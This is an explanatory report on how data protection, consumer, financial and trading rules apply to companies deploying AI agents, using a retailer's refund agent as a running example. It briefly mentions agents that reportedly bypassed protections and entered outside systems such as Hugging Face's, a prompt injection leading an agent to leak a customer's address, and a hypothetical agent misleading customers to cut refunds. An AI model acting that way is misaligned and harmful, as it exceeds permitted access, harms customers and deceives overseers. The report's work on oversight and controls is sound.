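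Whether processing is necessary depends on its purpose. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says the new risks of agents include purposes that are too broad and processing more information than a task needs. If the retailer's stated purpose is "improving customer service", almost any search of a customer's history looks necessary. If the purpose is "deciding this refund claim", an agent that reads three years of orders to judge whether the customer seems honest has probably processed more than it needs. The retailer is responsible for that search even though nobody there planned it.

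The agent may also handle data that has extra protection. A complaint about a faulty blood glucose meter suggests that the customer has diabetes, and the GDPR restricts the use of health data more tightly than the use of ordinary purchase data. The retailer can reduce this risk by not letting the agent save its own conclusions about customers.

National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026) raises the question of how a company can comply when it may have no real control over what an agent collects. The retailer doesn't need to predict the refund agent's steps if separate software decides which record the agent can open. A personal assistant with access to someone's whole inbox is a harder case because it will read messages from people who don't know it exists.

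The GDPR also requires security appropriate to the risk, and regular tests of whether that security works. If a prompt injection makes the agent send one customer's address to another, that is a personal data breach. The retailer must report the breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the retailer must also tell the customer whose address was sent. A retailer without usable logs might never find out about the breach, but the lack of logs could itself count as poor security.

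A company must carry out a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment covers the planned use, whether it is necessary and proportionate, and the risks and safeguards. The refund agent probably needs one, since it applies new technology to the records of several hundred thousand people. Mondaq advises companies to update their templates to cover agents' greater autonomy and access. In a good assessment, the retailer would record why the agent needs each permission. Outsiders will seldom read it, because the company has to consult the regulator only if a high risk remains after the safeguards.

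Breaching the minimisation rule can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for poor security is half that.

### Decisions without a person

The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Refusing credit usually qualifies, closing a customer's account for suspected fraud might, and refusing a €40 refund probably doesn't. A company may automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human review, give their view and contest the result.

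The retailer could not avoid these duties by adding a clerk who approves whatever the credit agent recommends. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The ruling seems realistic about human approval, given how rarely Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands.

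The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed some of the restrictions on automated decisions, according to the law firm Howes Percival. For most personal data, companies no longer need to fit one of the EU's three exceptions, but they still have to offer human review and a way to contest the decision.

Reviewing decisions only on request takes far less work than having clerks approve every one. If an AI system refuses 4,000 of 5,000 refund claims a day and 2 per cent of the refused customers object, clerks have 80 cases a day to review, or about four hours' work. But a right to review corrects little besides wrongful refusals, since few customers will object to an overpayment or notice a data leak.

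### What British regulators expect

A retailer that sells to people in Britain must also follow the UK's own version of the GDPR. On 8 October 2026, the ICO announced that ten developers of foundation models (large models that companies adapt for many purposes), including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had made or promised data protection changes, such as clearer information and stronger ways for people to exercise their rights. In the same statement, the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents and said it had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI about recent tests and deployments. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance".

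The ICO's enquiries concern reports that agents bypassed protections and entered outside systems such as Hugging Face's. The ICO wants to know what risk assessments and safeguards the developers and their testing partners had at the time. Unlike many AI laws, data protection law applies even before a product is released, so it can cover an internal test that involves somebody's personal data.

According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects companies to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and to match permissions and approval thresholds to the risk. The regulator also suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. It questions whether one general explanation at the start is enough when an agent's sources and recipients of data change with every run. Further notices may annoy users, but the ICO thinks the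 law may require them. The refund agent should need few of these if it always uses the same order record and payment company.

These expectations are not yet formal guidance. The call for evidence closed on 20 November. Malcolm (2026), an ICO executive director, writes in the blog post *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that the guidance is due in spring 2027. The ICO is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. It acknowledges that current ways of training foundation models are technically hard to reconcile with data protection law, and has raised this with the government.

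On 30 October, the ICO and the UK's regulators for competition, finance and communications published a joint statement through the DRCF, the forum in which they cooperate. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for consumers. Poultney (2026) reported that the four regulators hold organisations responsible for the agents they deploy and for complying with existing law. The statement creates no new duties, but a company will find it harder to claim later that it thought agents were unregulated.

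Consumer law may be the most expensive of these existing laws for the retailer that runs the refund agent. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance on agents in March 2026. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CMA Focus On Agentic AI And Impact On Consumers* (2026), consumer law applies to an agent's conduct as it does to a person's, with fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. If the retailer instructed its agent to keep refunds low, and the agent told customers with faulty kettles that they had no right to their money back, the CMA could fine the retailer for misleading them even if no manager had seen the messages. The maximum fine for a retailer with a turnover of €400 million would be €40 million.

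The regulators have also started to supervise individual products. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, DRCF (2026) set out what it expects of firms that launch personal agents. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) explains that firms should check both the version they launch and later changes against the law. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK in November. It amended its consumer terms after discussions with the CMA and agreed to a monitoring and reporting arrangement with the ICO. The regulators obtained both without a new law, though the ICO arrangement is voluntary.

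### California's audit for companies with a lot of data

The GDPR does not require regular outside audits. California comes closer with a rule under its privacy law, in force since 1 January 2026, that requires some companies to have a yearly cybersecurity audit. It covers companies with annual revenue above about $26.6 million that processed the personal data of at least 250,000 Californian consumers or households in the previous year. For sensitive data, such as health information, the threshold is 50,000 consumers. The rule also covers companies that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

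Companies with revenue above $100 million in 2026 must complete their first audit report, covering 2027, by 1 April 2028. Those with revenue between $50 million and $100 million have until April 2029, and smaller ones have until April 2030.

If all of the retailer's 400,000 customers lived in California and its revenue were high enough, it would need this audit. Narrowing the agent's access would not remove the duty, which depends on how many people's data the company processes. But the audit would examine that access, because the rule lists access controls and logs among its subjects. The auditor may not base findings mainly on what managers say, so interviewing the customer service manager alone would not be enough.

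The auditor may be an employee if they are independent and do not report to the executive in charge of cyber security. The company has to send the state only a certificate that it completed the audit, not the report, and does not have to tell its customers what the auditor found. An auditor used to checking staff accounts might also overlook those of an AI agent.

### Limits on trading software

Regulators have controlled automated access to money longest in share trading, where software can send thousands of orders a second without a person approving each one. Some American brokers used to let customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, much as a company might lend an AI agent its payment credentials without checking the payments it makes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended the brokers' practice with its Market Access Rule, adopted in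 2010.

The rule requires brokers to run automatic checks before an order reaches the exchange. The checks must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like mistakes because of their price, their size or their similarity to earlier orders. The broker must generally control these checks itself, review them regularly, and have its chief executive certify every year that the checks comply with the rule.

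The EU regulation RTS 6 has applied to algorithmic trading since January 2018. Its main requirements could be adapted to refunds with fairly few changes.

| Duty under RTS 6 | What it does in trading | A version for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Block orders above a set price, value or volume | The payment system rejects a refund of €201 |
| Execution throttle | Disables a strategy after a set number of repeats until a designated employee turns it back on | Refunds pause after 50 claims for the same product in an hour |
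| Kill function | Cancels any or all unexecuted orders immediately | One command cancels every refund waiting for the evening payment run |
| Real-time alerts | Warn staff within five seconds | A clerk hears at once when hourly refunds double |
| Yearly self-assessment | Risk staff write a report, internal auditors check it and senior managers approve it | Someone outside customer service checks the report |

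The definition of the kill function is particularly useful because it covers orders that are still waiting as well as the software that sent them. A retailer that could halt its model but not cancel the €50,000 of queued refunds in the earlier example would fail the same test.

Regulators are now extending this approach to AI more generally. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will cover significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). If firms notice near misses, reporting them could reveal a weak limit before anyone loses money. In a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England, 80 per cent of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out, so most of these agents still have much less autonomy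 than trading software.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's October 2013 order, Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When the market opened, the missed server ran the old function, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when a customer's order had been filled. It made more than 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

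The Market Access Rule had been in force for about a year. Knight had set limits, but they could not stop an order. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it, and Knight ended up with positions worth several billion dollars. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began to run the old function too.

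The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. It also found that the chief executive's yearly certification had not certified what the rule required. The fine was less than 3 per cent of Knight's loss, so the risk of such a loss was a much stronger reason to control its software than the risk of a fine, but neither was enough. A single test order above the $2 million limit could have revealed that the limit was ineffective, which the certification did not do.

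In a later case, such controls stopped only part of a mistaken order. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. A pop-up showed him hundreds of warnings, but he could dismiss them without scrolling through the list, and they stopped none of the order. The bank's hard limits then blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024.

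### Where the comparison with trading fails

A trading order consists of a few fields, such as a share, a price and a quantity, and code can compare each with a limit. Code can check a refund in much the same way, but not an e-mail, which is free text. The trading rules are therefore a good model for controlling an agent's access to money, but not its access to data.

A trading firm can also use share prices as an independent check on its software. If the software offers to pay $50 for a share that trades at $10, something is wrong. The retailer has no comparable way to check whether a kettle is broken, so its limits can cap the cost of false claims but can't show which claims are false.

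Unlike the refund agent, which acts on text from strangers, trading software mostly acts on numbers from exchanges. In April 2013, though, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and American share prices fell sharply for a few minutes, probably in part because trading programs were reading the news. Even so, a manipulated agent can take any action its tools allow, whereas a trading program that misreads a headline can only trade.

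Incentives also differ, because Knight lost its own money and knew within the hour. When an agent leaks a record, the customer bears most of the harm and the company may never find out. Trading firms also need a licence, and exchanges keep a second set of records that a regulator can check, but any shop can connect an agent to its customer database without telling anyone.

### What contracts can divide, and what they cannot

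If the retailer buys its agent as a service, the supplier will usually be a processor under the GDPR, a company that handles personal data on the instructions of the controller, here the retailer. The two must have a contract that requires the supplier to follow documented instructions, keep the data secure, delete or return it when the service ends, and let the retailer audit the supplier. A small retailer will rarely inspect a large supplier in person and will probably have to accept a summary of somebody else's audit. If the supplier uses customers' complaints to train models for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

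Contracts can also deal with changes to the agent. Legal 500 gives the example of a retailer that accepts an agent that checks order status but wants to assess separately a feature that lets it start a return or request a refund. If the supplier has a general right to update its service, it could add that feature overnight. The contract should therefore set out what the agent may do at first and how the retailer approves anything new.

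But a contract cannot remove the retailer's liability to its customers. Under the GDPR, if the retailer and the supplier are both responsible for the same damage, a customer can claim the full amount from either. Suppose a leak costs 10,000 customers €100 each, €1 million in total, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees of €60,000. The customers can claim the whole €1 million from the retailer. If the limit is valid, the retailer can recover only €60,000 from the supplier, even if the supplier caused most of the damage.

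Firms also keep their duties to regulators when they use AI systems. The FCA holds regulated firms and their senior managers responsible for compliance whether they build an AI system or buy it, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. The FCA also asks firms to consider whether they should accept payments that a customer's agent instructs, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. Under RTS 6, a trading firm likewise remains fully responsible for software it buys.

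Running the model on its own servers may make a retailer less dependent on suppliers, but it can also leave the retailer with more legal liability. *Data Security Council unveils India-specific agentic AI liability guide* (Das, 2026) reports on an Indian industry guide to this issue. According to the guide, a company that controls the whole system would probably become the main party legally responsible for it, with nobody else to share the liability, though it could also inspect and restrict the system. The guide also rejects treating liability as a choice between the user and the supplier, since several companies usually influence what an agent does.

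Some large buyers avoid these questions by forbidding their suppliers to use agents. Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI* says such clauses have become almost standard and objects that they also ban harmless uses, such as an agent that manages a supplier's own invoices and never touches the buyer's data. It cites a study in which an AI assistant helped customer support staff resolve about 15 per cent more issues an hour. A clause that forbids suppliers' agents to open the buyer's customer records without the buyer's approval would protect the same data and still allow the invoicing agent.
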